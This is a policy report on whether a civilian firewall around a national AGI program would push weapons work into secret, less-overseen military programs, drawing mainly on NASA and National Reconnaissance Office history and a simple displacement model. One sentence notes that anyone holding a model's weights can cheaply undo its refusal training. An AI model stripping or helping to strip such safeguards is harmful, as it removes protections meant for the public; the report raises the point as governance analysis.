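# Does barring weapons work from a civilian AI program push it into secret military programs?

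## What the displacement argument claims and how to test it

Governments that fund a powerful new technology usually want both civilian and military uses from it, and they must decide whether one organization should pursue both. One option is a civilian firewall, which is a rule in law, in a charter or in an organization's structure that keeps weapons and other military work out of a civilian program. NASA has worked under such a rule since Congress created it in 1958, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has had one since 1954. In Germany, more than 70 universities and research institutions have adopted "civil clauses" to the same effect (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025, *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*).

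The idea now comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Private companies build today's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some writers think a government might one day run this work itself, and some proposals for such a program would make it civilian by law. The displacement argument is an objection to that requirement. According to this argument, if the law barred a national AGI program from weapons work, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would still want the weapons and would build them in another program that fewer people know about and even fewer can stop.

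Displacement means military work moving to another body because a rule bars the civilian program from doing it. Most of the dispute is about whether the rule caused the move. A separate program is any military or intelligence effort outside the civilian program, whatever its cause. A baseline program is a separate program that the government would have run even without a firewall, so it does not count as displacement.

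### Why people want a firewall

Firewalls differ in where they allow military work to continue. Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", but its member states remain free to do such work elsewhere. The physicist John Ellis, in a chapter of the volume by Altmann and colleagues, describes partner institutes with fences across their campuses, separating military groups from civilian ones. Only the civilian groups may collaborate with CERN.

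American space law took a different approach. In NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), the original text of the statute, Congress put a civilian agency in charge of the country's aeronautical and space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense, which it assigned to the Department of Defense. The president would decide doubtful cases and could let both bodies work on the same activity. The Act divided work between agencies more than it banned any, and officials were following it when military space work went to the Pentagon after 1958.

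Public trust is one reason to bar weapons work from a civilian AI program. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for an open, civilian-led national program modeled on Apollo. Chessen is a former US diplomat and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to defense work. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support, partly because of its association with nuclear weapons and partly because of fear of radiation. A firewall could help with the first cause but not the second. Chessen and Martell don't ask for a firewall, however. They praise Apollo for producing technology with both civilian and military uses, and they expect the same of an AGI program.

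Open research and foreign partners tend to go together. CERN's convention requires the laboratory to publish its results, and the Space Act tells NASA to share information about its work as widely as is practicable and appropriate. Ellis gives the military ban much of the credit for CERN attracting some 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries, including teams from India and Pakistan and from Iran and the United States. He recalls a visit to a research group where talks were going well but ended when the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. Foreign funding can also depend on keeping military research out. Russia paid about 27 percent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a facility that the German laboratory DESY operates. Alexander Glazov of DESY, writing in the same volume, thinks military research there would make such contributions highly unlikely in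 the future. But a ban on military work does not protect partnerships from politics. CERN's ban was still in force when its council decided, after Russia invaded Ukraine, not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes.

When the White House was deciding who should run space research, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, reported that many scientists opposed putting all of it under the Department of Defense. He insisted that any plan had to attract the country's best scientific minds (Killian, *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development*, 1957). Glazov makes a similar point about DESY, where many physicists chose their field because it was not military. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) finds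 that most commercial AI firms appear willing to work with the Pentagon, despite the publicity around Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. However, a firm's willingness is weak evidence of whether its individual engineers would stay or resign.

The last reason is alarm among rivals. Killian worried that military control would make the United States seem to be bending all its space research to military ends. The stakes in AI could be higher. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might reassure countries that fear what it would do with very powerful AI. If the fear grew strong enough, they argue, a rival might attack first. To be fully reassured, rivals would have to believe both that the American systems they know about cannot or will not threaten their survival and that there are no highly capable systems they do not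 know about. Confirming the second might take intrusive checks, such as tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out secret data centers. Rivals may also ignore which organization built a system. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from the private company DeepMind, as evidence of US state power.

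Displacement threatens some of these benefits more than others. A physicist who joined CERN to avoid weapons work still avoids it if her government builds missiles elsewhere. Open publication and foreign partnerships can also continue alongside a military program that someone else runs. Displacement is a greater threat to reassuring rivals, who must believe both that the known program does no weapons work and that no hidden program does. A firewall around the known program supports only the first belief, and a hidden program would undermine the second.

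Some supporters of firewalls accept and even recommend displacement. Glazov writes that if military research must grow, governments should put it in dedicated, properly secured facilities in less populated areas. For him, moving military work out of civilian programs is the purpose of a firewall. Displacement is an objection only for people who care about the total amount of military work or about who oversees it.

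### Four claims that can fail separately

Writers on AI more often imply the displacement argument than state it, and it tends to appear in lists of ways a restriction could backfire. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a related claim, that a pause on AI development would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. A pause would do this by closing the lawful route, whereas a firewall leaves one open because the defense ministry may still do the work barred from the civilian program. Displacement by a firewall is therefore easier to believe, since it requires no cheating. Because the work moves lawfully, legislators can also attach conditions to the military program that takes it on.

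Set out in full, the argument makes four claims:

1. The demand for military work persists after the rule comes in.
2. The firewall, and not something else, moves the work.
3. The new home is more secret than the civilian program would have been.
4. The new home is less overseen.

The first claim seems to hold for AI. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign that the government wants military uses. But military work also needs people and equipment. According to the archival note to Killian's memorandum, the government gave its scientific satellite program a low priority in 1955. Officials worried less about money than about even a small civilian program taking scarce staff and test facilities away from ballistic missiles. A military program could likewise do less, or do it later, if it had no access to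 the civilian program's people and machines. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University, another contributor to the volume by Altmann and colleagues, defends civil clauses for roughly this reason. He concedes that they cannot stop civilian research from being militarily relevant, but says they can raise the barriers to military research.

The displacement rate is the share of the barred military work that reappears elsewhere, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The rate could be higher for AI because trained models can be copied. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run and adapt it. Rocket engineers who lose access to a test stand have to build another, but a military laboratory with a copy of a civilian program's weights would begin with the most expensive step already done. Patell and Guest also note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo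 the training that makes a model refuse certain requests.

Even if all the military work turns up in a separate program, the second claim can be false. American space policy shows how. Killian took it as a starting assumption in December 1957 that the Department of Defense would go ahead with a space program of its own, and he listed an Air Force reconnaissance satellite as already in development. Congress passed the Space Act seven months later. Before NASA existed, as Eisenhower (1960) recalled in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments*, the Department of Defense had been responsible for all the nation's space activities, including scientific ones. On that evidence the firewall took civilian work out of a military home, and much of the military effort it left behind was a baseline program. (The National Reconnaissance Office, the secret spy-satellite agency that came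 later, needs its own examination.)

The third claim compares military programs with a civilian one, but people who make the argument usually consider only the military side. Military work can be very secret. Congress can fund it through a classified annex, the secret part of a budget law or directive, which only cleared officials and legislators see. The Pentagon can put it in a special access program, a classified program that limits who may know of it more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules do. Patell and Guest describe a further tier, the "waived" program, for which the secretary of defense may leave information out of the usual reports and tell only four people on each of the congressional defense and intelligence committees: the chair, the ranking member, the staff director and a security manager. But a civilian program that did weapons work would have secret parts too, and moving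 them to the Pentagon might change little.

A separate military program also doesn't have to be secret. Japan's national science council pledged in 1950 never to take part in research for war. In 2015 the Japanese defense ministry started a fund that openly invited universities to propose projects with possible defense uses. Because the fund was public, the council could study it, criticize it and restate its pledge in 2017.

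The fourth claim needs separate treatment because secrecy is easily confused with a lack of oversight. Oversight means review of a program by people outside it who can see what it does and can change or stop it, such as legislators, auditors and courts. A secret program can be well overseen if a few cleared outsiders have full access and control its money, and a public program can have almost no oversight. For example, Patell and Guest note that several American AI companies explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks, yet Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that AI development was taking place mainly in the private sector with minimal oversight. She imagines a government takeover and proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models.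 Such a board could restrain a secret project, but she counts it as part of the project's leadership, so it would provide oversight as defined here only if its members were outside the project.

Suppose a civilian AGI agency answers only to its own director and a friendly board, while the Pentagon's program has to justify its budget every year to cleared legislators who can cut it. Moving weapons work from the agency to the Pentagon would make it more secret but also better overseen, so the first three claims would hold and the fourth would fail.

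### Four questions to put to each case

History does not come with the four claims already sorted. These questions help to pull them apart:

1. Did the separate program begin before the rule?
2. What reason did its founders give?
3. Who could see it and stop it?
4. Did the civilian program stay civilian?

The quickest check on causation is the order of events. The firewall cannot have created a military program that was already running. It may still have contributed to that program's later growth, so budgets and staff numbers after the rule matter as much as the founding date. A military program that started after the firewall was not necessarily caused by it either, because officials sometimes plan the civilian and military programs together. At a White House meeting in March 1958, for example, the president's advisers planned a new civilian space agency, with military space work under a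 Pentagon research office, and rejected schemes that would combine the two, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary (1958).

Evidence of displacement would be a founder writing, in effect, "we cannot do this over there, so we will do it here". Killian thought the military space program had to stay close to the missile program because space rockets needed the same engines, launch crews and test ranges as missiles. That reason would have applied with or without a civilian agency. Gates and Glennan, the heads of the two organizations, later gave a different reason in *Memorandum From Gates and Glennan to Eisenhower*. They wanted a strong civilian program and a strong military one, with clear lines of responsibility between them. Neither document describes the military program as a way around a restriction. Internal papers are better evidence than speeches here, since officials who set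 up a secret program have good reason to give the public another story.

The third question covers both seeing a program, which means having its budget, aims and results, and stopping it, which means being able to withhold money, change the law or win in court. The answers can differ. The Space Act shows how a reporting rule can seem complete but leave gaps. It required the president to send Congress a report every January on the space activities of all US agencies, including military ones, but barred classified information from the report unless the president authorized its release. Members of Congress who relied on the report would have learned least about the secret work. They may have had other sources of information, and a fair answer has to look for them.

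The fourth question is whether the firewall actually kept military work out of the civilian agency. If the agency quietly kept doing such work, the rule displaced less than its text suggests. Separation can also be partial. The Space Act kept NASA from directing weapons work but made it a national objective to pass discoveries of military value to the defense agencies. A civilian program can therefore contribute to a military one without doing military work itself. Firewalls can also be removed. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, effectively barred public funding for military research at civil institutions from the 1990s and relaxed the rule in 2018. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that excludes civil clauses at its universities. These changes allow the reverse of displacement, with military work moving into civilian institutions.

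None of the four questions measures demand directly, and this leaves a bias that is hard to remove. Historians write about separate programs that existed. If a firewall ended a line of military work, there may be no program, archive or scandal to study. Well-known cases will therefore tend to make the displacement rate look higher than it was.

### When a firewall leaves more work unoverseen

All four claims are probably partly true in most cases. Whether the firewall makes things worse then depends on how much work moves and how much of that work escapes oversight. The calculation below illustrates this with numbers invented for this report.

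Let M be the military work that the civilian program would do if it had no firewall, and B the baseline work that goes on separately in any case. Let u_c be the share of military work that escapes oversight inside the civilian program, and u_s the share that escapes it in a separate one. Without a firewall, the unoverseen work comes to

u_c × M + u_s × B.

With a firewall, the civilian program does no military work. A fraction r of it, the displacement rate, reappears in the separate program, so the unoverseen work comes to

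u_s × (r × M + B).

Subtract the first amount from the second. The baseline term cancels, and M × (r × u_s − u_c) remains. This is positive, meaning that the firewall increases unoverseen work, only if

r > u_c / u_s.

For example, a civilian program might contain 100 units of military work, with another 50 units done outside it. If 30 percent of the work inside (u_c = 0.3) and 60 percent of the work outside (u_s = 0.6) escapes oversight, then each place has 30 unoverseen units before the firewall, 60 in all. The break-even rate is u_c / u_s = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

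| Displacement rate r | Military work in the separate program after the firewall | Unoverseen work (60 before the firewall) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 130 | 78 |
| 1 | 150 | 90 |

If 80 percent of the work moves, the firewall adds 18 units of work without oversight, but if only 20 percent moves, it removes 18. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about the firewall because they guess differently about r.

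Under this ratio, the better the oversight inside the civilian program, the less displacement it takes for a firewall to do harm. If u_c falls to 0.06, for example, the break-even rate falls to 0.1. On this one measure, someone who trusts a civilian AGI agency to be unusually open to inspection has a reason to let it do the weapons work. If the civilian program is as badly overseen as the separate one, u_c equals u_s, and a firewall does no harm at any rate of displacement.

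The amount of work already outside the civilian program does not affect the break-even rate, but it does affect how much the question matters. In the original example, which starts with 50 units outside, a displacement rate of 0.8 raises the amount of work without oversight by 30 percent. If 1,000 units start outside, the same rate raises it from 630 to 648 units, or about 3 percent. In a country whose armed forces already run a large AI effort, the firewall may therefore have only a minor influence on how much work lacks oversight.

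The formula leaves out the reasons for having a firewall, such as gaining foreign partners, publishing openly or calming a rival. A government might accept 18 more units of work without oversight in exchange for these benefits, but the formula can't be used to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. The formula also treats every unit of work as equally dangerous, although one autonomous weapon project without oversight could matter more than fifty logistics projects.

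The formula also holds u_s fixed, although a firewall could change it. A larger separate program might make work easier to hide, or it might draw more attention from legislators. In the example, if u_s rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.36, because the extra secrecy would cover the baseline work as well as the work that moved. A legislature could instead lower u_s by writing oversight rules for the separate program into the same law as the firewall. If those rules cut u_s to 0.4, the break-even rate would rise to 1, meaning all 100 units could move and unoverseen work would still be 60.

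## NASA and the secret National Reconnaissance Office

The historical record mostly contradicts the idea that making NASA civilian drove American spy satellites into secrecy, although NASA did affect how the secret program developed. From the dates alone, the American space program looks like the best historical example of such displacement. Congress created NASA, an open civilian agency, in 1958. Three years later the government set up the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to build and run its spy satellites, and it did not admit that the office existed until 1992.

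### What the Space Act divided

The Space Act left defense work, including the research it required, to the Pentagon and gave NASA the rest. Congress divided the work by purpose rather than technology, so a camera in orbit could fall under NASA or the Pentagon, depending on whether it was meant to map forests or count bombers.

Congress divided responsibility for directing the work between NASA and the Pentagon, but it did not forbid them to help each other. In the law's original text, which NASA reproduces, Congress ordered them to keep each other "fully and currently informed" through a committee with equal numbers from each. Military officers could serve at NASA with the president's approval, and other agencies could give NASA vehicles and equipment free of charge.

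The clause assigned work only to NASA and the Pentagon. It did not mention the CIA, which had been developing a spy satellite for more than five months when Eisenhower signed the Act on July 29, 1958. The clause was still in the U.S. Code (2020) almost word for word, so a change in the rule cannot explain later shifts in how closely NASA and the military worked together.

### The spy satellites came first

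The Air Force issued a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite in March 1955, according to Richelson (2007) in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*. By April 1956 it had a development plan for the program, WS-117L. The plan estimated the cost at nearly $115 million and scheduled a working system for completion by late 1963, according to Haines in *National Reconnaissance Office*. But the satellite's 1956 budget was limited to $3 million, according to Erickson (2005) in *Into the Unknown Together*, and the work moved slowly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

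One WS-117L satellite design would scan its photographs in orbit and radio them to the ground, and another would drop the exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. Killian and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, doubted that the radio version could return enough detail with the technology of the time, and they thought the Air Force was moving too slowly. They wanted the capsule version to go to the small CIA and Air Force team that had built the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above Soviet air defenses. Eisenhower approved this in February 1958, and the new program became CORONA.

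Hall recounts in *The NRO at Forty* that after Sputnik, reporters correctly identified WS-117L as a reconnaissance program, which distressed Eisenhower, who insisted on absolute secrecy in intelligence. On his orders, the Air Force pretended to cancel the capsule satellite while the CIA quietly took it over. The public heard only of a biomedical research project called DISCOVERER. Military work did move into a more secret program, but it moved because of press coverage, almost eight months before NASA opened.

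| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1955 | The Air Force issues its requirement for a reconnaissance satellite |
| April 1956 | The Air Force completes its development plan for WS-117L |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| February 1958 | Eisenhower approves CORONA |
| July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the Space Act |
| October 1958 | NASA opens |
| May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down a U-2 and capture its pilot |
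| August 1960 | CORONA returns its first film; Eisenhower takes SAMOS out of ordinary Air Force command |
| September 1961 | The Pentagon and the CIA found the NRO |

SAMOS was the new name for what remained of WS-117L after the CIA took CORONA. In late August 1960 Eisenhower put it under Joseph Charyk, the civilian under secretary of the Air Force, who reported directly to the secretary of defense, bypassing the Air Force's generals and their staff. On September 6, 1961, the Pentagon and the CIA agreed to combine SAMOS, CORONA and the government's spy planes in a National Reconnaissance Program, which the NRO would manage. Richelson (2000) reproduces the letter that recorded the agreement.

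Haines and Hall wrote their histories for the NRO, which has an interest in a flattering account of its origins. But Richelson, an independent researcher who obtained many of the documents through the Freedom of Information Act, gives the same order of events.

One spy satellite won approval after NASA opened, and it is the closest thing to displacement in this history. In March 1958 Reid Mayo, an engineer at the Naval Research Laboratory, thought of putting a radar detector from a submarine periscope into a satellite to detect Soviet air defense radars. When NASA opened that October, it took most of the engineers from Vanguard, the laboratory's scientific satellite program. The laboratory's research director kept some of them because he believed the Navy still needed people who could build spacecraft, according to *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* (Berkowitz, 2011). Eisenhower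 approved Mayo's satellite, later called GRAB, in August 1959.

The Navy would probably have built GRAB with or without the Space Act. Mayo had the idea before NASA existed, and his laboratory had developed the submarine detector that GRAB relied on. If NASA had been free to do military work, though, the whole Vanguard team might have moved there and taken GRAB along.

### Why officials hid the satellites

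Most of the recorded reasons for secrecy concern the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had given the U-2 to the CIA partly because he considered a flight over Russia by uniformed personnel "an act of war, legally". In August 1960, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet leadership would feel compelled to react if Washington acknowledged its reconnaissance satellites. The loss of the U-2 three months earlier had made this fear more immediate. Richelson writes that both Eisenhower and Kennedy worried that an open admission would lead the Soviets to go beyond protests and interfere with the satellites. Eisenhower was so cautious that he personally approved each use of GRAB over Soviet territory.

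Some insiders thought secrecy was a mistake. Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, the worst possible impression for a program that needed other countries to tolerate it. He lost the argument, and neither side cited the Space Act or any limit on what NASA could do.

Berkowitz notes that Killian and Land wanted the reconnaissance office to be civilian as well as secret, because a military spacecraft openly crossing Soviet territory might seem provocative. So the NRO's first director was a civilian official. The office remained secret and still did military work under civilian control.

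Rivalry between the CIA and the Air Force explains the NRO's structure better than it explains the office's secrecy. In July 1961 Charyk sent the secretary of defense two drafts, one for an office run jointly by the CIA and the Air Force and the other for a single official in the Pentagon. An attached memo favored the joint office. It warned that joint management would depend on trust between two people, but it objected more strongly to the other plan because the Pentagon's normal methods were "completely foreign" to covert work. None of the reasons Richelson reports from the memo involves NASA. The rivalry continued after the NRO was founded, and between 1961 and 1965 the two sides signed four agreements about who controlled the office.

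Haines does see one connection with NASA. NASA had taken overall direction of human spaceflight away from the Air Force, though the Air Force kept trying with projects such as the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. Long-range missiles had also made its bombers less important. Reconnaissance became more valuable to the Air Force, so it fought harder to keep it. The creation of NASA therefore probably worsened the Air Force's struggle with the CIA, but that struggle was over who would run satellites that the government intended to build anyway.

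The military developed its own weather satellites even though no rule barred the civilian program from serving it. In 1961 NASA and the Department of Commerce were developing weather satellites under instructions to serve both civil and military users. Charyk needed forecasts of cloud over the Soviet Union and China so that CORONA would not waste film, and he did not believe the civilian program would deliver them in time. He started a cheap, single-purpose program, which launched its first satellite in August 1962. If the Space Act had barred NASA from making military forecasts, this program would look like clear evidence that the ban had pushed the work into the military.

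### Did NASA make secrecy easier?

A civilian rule could have helped to keep spy satellites secret without being the reason for them. One argument for this begins in 1955, before NASA existed, when the Eisenhower administration approved a scientific satellite for an international research year. According to what historians call the freedom of space theory, as The Space Review summarizes it, officials meant this ostensibly civilian satellite to establish a right to fly over foreign territory, so that spy satellites could later do the same. Historians disagree about how much this motive mattered. Erickson sees the need to watch the Soviet Union as the main force behind all of Eisenhower's space programs. If that is right, the secret program shaped the civilian one more than the reverse.

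The government then promoted NASA's flights as demonstrations that the United States used space for peaceful science, according to David (2015), in *NASA's Secret Relationships*. Because NASA ran a public program, the Pentagon could keep its own almost completely secret. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration classified details of all military space programs as Secret or above. Hiding only the sensitive projects would have drawn attention to them, and officials justified the blanket rule with the saying "at night all cats are grey". It is hard to imagine a combined agency applying the same rule while also sending astronauts into orbit on television and publishing scientific results.

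This is a good argument, but the timing limits it. SAMOS remained partly public for more than two years after NASA opened. Officials began sharply cutting what they told the press about it in January 1961, when Kennedy took office. NASA had existed throughout, so something else must have changed, and the U-2 affair and the new administration are the most likely causes. CORONA was also secret before NASA existed, and its cover story relied on a supposed research project within WS-117L. An open civilian agency probably made it politically easier for officials to hide more of the military program, but they had decided to hide the most important part before the agency existed.

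### What Congress could see

The government did not officially acknowledge that it photographed other countries from space until President Carter did so in a speech on October 1, 1978. It acknowledged the NRO on September 18, 1992. The original reason for secrecy had weakened long before then. Khrushchev reportedly told Charles de Gaulle in 1960 that he objected to spy planes but not to satellites, and in 1963 he suggested that satellites could replace inspectors in checking an arms agreement. American officials still resisted disclosure for years because they thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

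It is unclear who in Congress knew about the NRO in its first decade. Some members learned of spy satellites through irregular channels. In October 1960 Congressman Bill Miller gave the secretary of defense a paper on SAMOS that contained information the Air Force considered classified. He apparently received it from a contractor and from the Air Force, which wanted to investigate the leak. In 1973 a congressional report mentioned the NRO by accident, so at least some members or staff knew of it by then. *The Washington Post* then published a long article about the office. The NRO prepared 33 pages of classified replies, apparently for members of Congress who might be worried by what the article said about cost overruns and avoidance of oversight.

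Congress had been funding the NRO all along. The budget for the NRO's central staff came through the Air Force. From 1965, a committee of three officials approved the whole reconnaissance budget each December, in time for the Pentagon to include it in its own request to the White House. A legislator without the right clearance could therefore vote for the NRO's money without knowing that it existed. Secrecy also affected the Senate's debate on the first strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. The Senate approved a text that relied on "national technical means", mostly satellites, to check compliance, but senators did not openly discuss the term's exact definition or the NRO's capabilities.

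The White House had much more control. Presidents approved the major programs, and from 1965 the president's science adviser sat on the three-member budget committee. But information could be hard to get even inside the executive branch. John McCone, who shared responsibility for the NRO as head of the CIA, complained that he "never knew the first damn thing" about its budget. He was fighting with the Air Force at the time and may have exaggerated.

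By the late 1980s, cleared legislators were in a much stronger position. In 1988 the NRO's director wrote to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee about plans to reorganize the office. In 1992 the committee said it wanted to make the NRO's existence public unless the president certified that this would seriously damage the country. Martin Faga, the NRO's director at the time, advised that this would be hard to certify.

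Two disputes over money followed, and habits the NRO had formed while it was secret contributed to both. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate committee said they were shocked to learn that a new NRO headquarters in Virginia might cost $350 million, nearly twice the latest figure they had heard. Members of the House intelligence committee disagreed, saying the NRO had briefed them properly. A joint review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress. But the NRO had broken budgeting guidelines by leaving the building's cost inside its general operating budget, where an outsider could not see the total.

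The second dispute involved more money. Congress had given the NRO money for satellites it did not yet need, often because older ones had lasted longer than expected, and the office had kept the money for later years. An estimate in summer 1995 put the unspent total at $1.7 billion, which rose to $3.7 billion after further review. Some newspapers reported that the office had lost the money. Berkowitz, who wrote for the NRO, says it never spent any of the money on unauthorized programs, and Senator Bob Kerrey said the Pentagon had known about the funds since at least 1989. But the NRO could not produce one firm figure. Its Air Force, CIA and Navy branches had each kept separate secret accounts, and few people had permission to see them all. Hall adds that the branches had not even reported the money to the comptroller at NRO headquarters.

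The secretary of defense and the CIA's director made the NRO's two top officials resign, and Congress took the money back for other defense projects. By the 1990s outsiders could punish the NRO, and they recovered billions of dollars from it. But they had trouble finding out how much money they could recover, a problem that secret accounting creates even when nobody is stealing.

### NASA's secret work

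NASA did a good deal of secret work for the intelligence agencies, although the Space Act was supposed to keep it civilian and leave military work to the Pentagon. Some of this work predated NASA. Hugh Dryden, who ran the aeronautics agency that NASA absorbed, had helped the CIA since the mid-1950s to pass off the U-2 as a weather research plane. He and other officials kept up the story at NASA, and it badly embarrassed the agency when the Soviets captured a U-2 pilot in May 1960. NASA then stopped taking a public part in cover stories but still gave advice on them in private. In 1962 Dryden advised the CIA on one for the A-12, the spy plane meant to replace the U-2.

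NASA engineers also worked directly on intelligence. From 1963 into the 1980s, a small group at the Langley Research Center in Virginia built models of Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft from classified photographs and tested them in wind tunnels. In aeronautics there was hardly any firewall. David notes that NASA's research centers openly helped develop almost every American military aircraft and some of their weapons, and that almost nobody objected.

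Secret technology also moved from military to civilian programs. NASA needed detailed photographs of the Moon to choose landing sites for Apollo. In August 1963 it signed a top secret agreement with the Pentagon on how it could obtain spy satellite cameras. The five Lunar Orbiter spacecraft that flew in 1966 and 1967 carried a camera system that the Air Force had developed for SAMOS. The intelligence agencies soon worried that NASA could not keep the secret under the agreement's separate procedures for open and secret contracts. Under a revised agreement in 1964, the NRO supplied the hardware to NASA as classified government equipment. The public saw the pictures but did not learn where the camera had come from.

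The most one-sided arrangement limited NASA's pictures of the Earth. In August 1965 NASA and the NRO agreed that NASA's cameras in low orbit could show nothing finer than about 20 meters, and that the NRO would review all NASA activities related to reconnaissance. The earliest CORONA cameras, five years before, could show details of about 12 meters, and later ones reached about 2 meters. The limit therefore kept civilian science well behind what the government had already flown. The intelligence agencies mainly feared that sharp public images of sensitive sites would provoke the Soviets into trying to restrict observation from space, and that open use of good cameras would reveal how good the secret ones were.

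From December 1965, intelligence officials examined astronauts' photographs before NASA could release them, and from 1968 NASA had to submit its plans for photographic experiments before each crewed mission. Both practices lasted until 1975. President Carter's 1978 space policy allowed images with a resolution as fine as 10 meters, case by case.

The displacement argument is about military work leaving a civilian program, but in this case the separate program also gained power over the civilian one. An office whose existence the government did not acknowledge could limit how good a camera scientists used to study crops or forests. If a firewall gives the military side a veto over publication, the civilian program may lose some of the openness that the firewall was partly meant to protect.

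NASA did not always give in. It refused to join a satellite program for measuring the Earth's shape until the Pentagon agreed to leave most of the data unclassified. In the 1970s the Pentagon wanted NASA to encrypt measurements of the ocean surface, which could help the Soviet Union aim missiles from submarines. NASA refused, but agreed to restrict the release of some of the data. It also proposed a different orbit for one satellite, SEASAT, to make the measurements less useful for aiming missiles. The US Navy objected because it wanted data from the original orbit to improve the accuracy of its own submarine missiles. Carter settled the dispute in 1977 by ordering open release of the data. By then SEASAT, a civilian satellite, was due to launch in 1978 into an orbit that suited American nuclear weapons.

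It is hard to judge how common such arrangements were, because David worked from declassified records, many of them heavily censored, and the files of several joint committees are still mostly secret. He collected the records for his book *Spies and Shuttles*. Lana Obradovic, who reviewed it in Strategic Studies Quarterly, praises the detail but finds little analysis of the relationship. The documents do show that NASA's leaders knowingly accepted secret work and secret limits for decades.

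### The Shuttle brought military launches into NASA

The Space Shuttle went further than any of these agreements. The Pentagon wanted the Shuttle to have a larger cargo bay than NASA needed, carry heavier payloads and steer farther sideways on its way back from orbit. NASA accepted these requirements because it needed the Pentagon's support to get the Shuttle approved, and President Nixon approved the larger version in January 1972. NASA paid most of the cost. The Pentagon spent heavily on a launch site in California and on other equipment but refused to pay for the orbiters.

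The plan was to launch all military satellites on the Shuttle by 1985 and give up the Pentagon's own backup rockets. Military flights would have priority, and NASA would withhold information about secret missions from the public. American spy satellites would then depend entirely on a civilian agency to reach orbit, under the same civil-military clause that Congress had passed in 1958.

Technical problems ended the plan. The Shuttle flew less often than NASA had promised and could not lift the heaviest reconnaissance satellites into the orbits they needed. In 1985, over NASA's objections, the Pentagon got President Reagan's approval to buy ten large rockets of its own. The Challenger accident in January 1986 then grounded the Shuttle for more than two and a half years, and Reagan ordered more rockets. After eight more secret missions between 1988 and 1992, the Pentagon stopped using the Shuttle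 to launch satellites.

Military launches moved into the civilian program because officials hoped this would make them cheaper and more frequent, and moved out again because the program's launches were unreliable. The firewall between civilian and military work did not change during either move, which is further evidence that the Space Act's wording had limited influence on where military space work took place.

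### Which of the four claims hold

Demand for military satellites clearly persisted after 1958, which is unsurprising because the Soviet missile force was growing and satellites were by far the best way to count it.

The claim that the firewall moved the work is mostly wrong, because CORONA and SAMOS were both under way before NASA opened, and GRAB was already an idea inside the Navy. M, the military work that NASA would have done without a firewall, was probably small, while the baseline work B was large, so even a displacement rate of 1 could have added little to the work that escaped oversight. M is uncertain, however. A NASA with no restrictions might have taken on military work over time, as it did with the Shuttle, but the CIA and the Air Force had strong reasons to keep reconnaissance for themselves.

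The NRO was more secret than NASA, but a fairer comparison is with the spy satellite program as it would have been if NASA had run it, since officials would have wanted to hide that too. NASA kept secrets about cameras, cover stories and Shuttle payloads. It probably could not have hidden an entire agency or justified the blanket classification of 1962. The case therefore partly supports the claim that moving such work to a separate agency makes it more secret.

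The claim about oversight is strongest for the 1960s and early 1970s, when few people in Congress could have known enough about the NRO to question it. It is weaker for later years, when the intelligence committees could force disclosures and take back money. The Shuttle suggests how military work might have fared under a civilian agency. In February 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published an unclassified report on the Pentagon's part in the Shuttle program, covering delays, extra costs and the shortfall in lifting power. The government did not acknowledge that the NRO existed until 1992.

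## Parallel rocket and spacecraft programs in the Army, Navy and Air Force

The American armed services were building rival missiles and satellites before any civilian space agency existed, mainly because they competed with each other. Civilian rules explain little of the duplication that came later. A military program can therefore do much the same work as a civilian one without having been created by restrictions on the civilian program.

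In the displacement argument, secrecy and loss of oversight also tend to be confused with duplication, in which two organizations do the same job. Duplication costs money but may be fully public, and any of the three can occur without the others.

### Thor and Jupiter

By the fall of 1954 the Air Force had ordered development of a missile called Thor "as soon as possible", according to *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 4*, a history of one of its test units. The Army wanted a missile with the same range, about 1,500 miles. Its rocket team was led by Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Germany during the Second World War. Air Force officials suggested breaking up the team and sharing out its members, but the secretary of the Army objected. In November 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson let both services go ahead. The Army's missile, Jupiter, was also meant for the Navy,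 which left the project about a year later.

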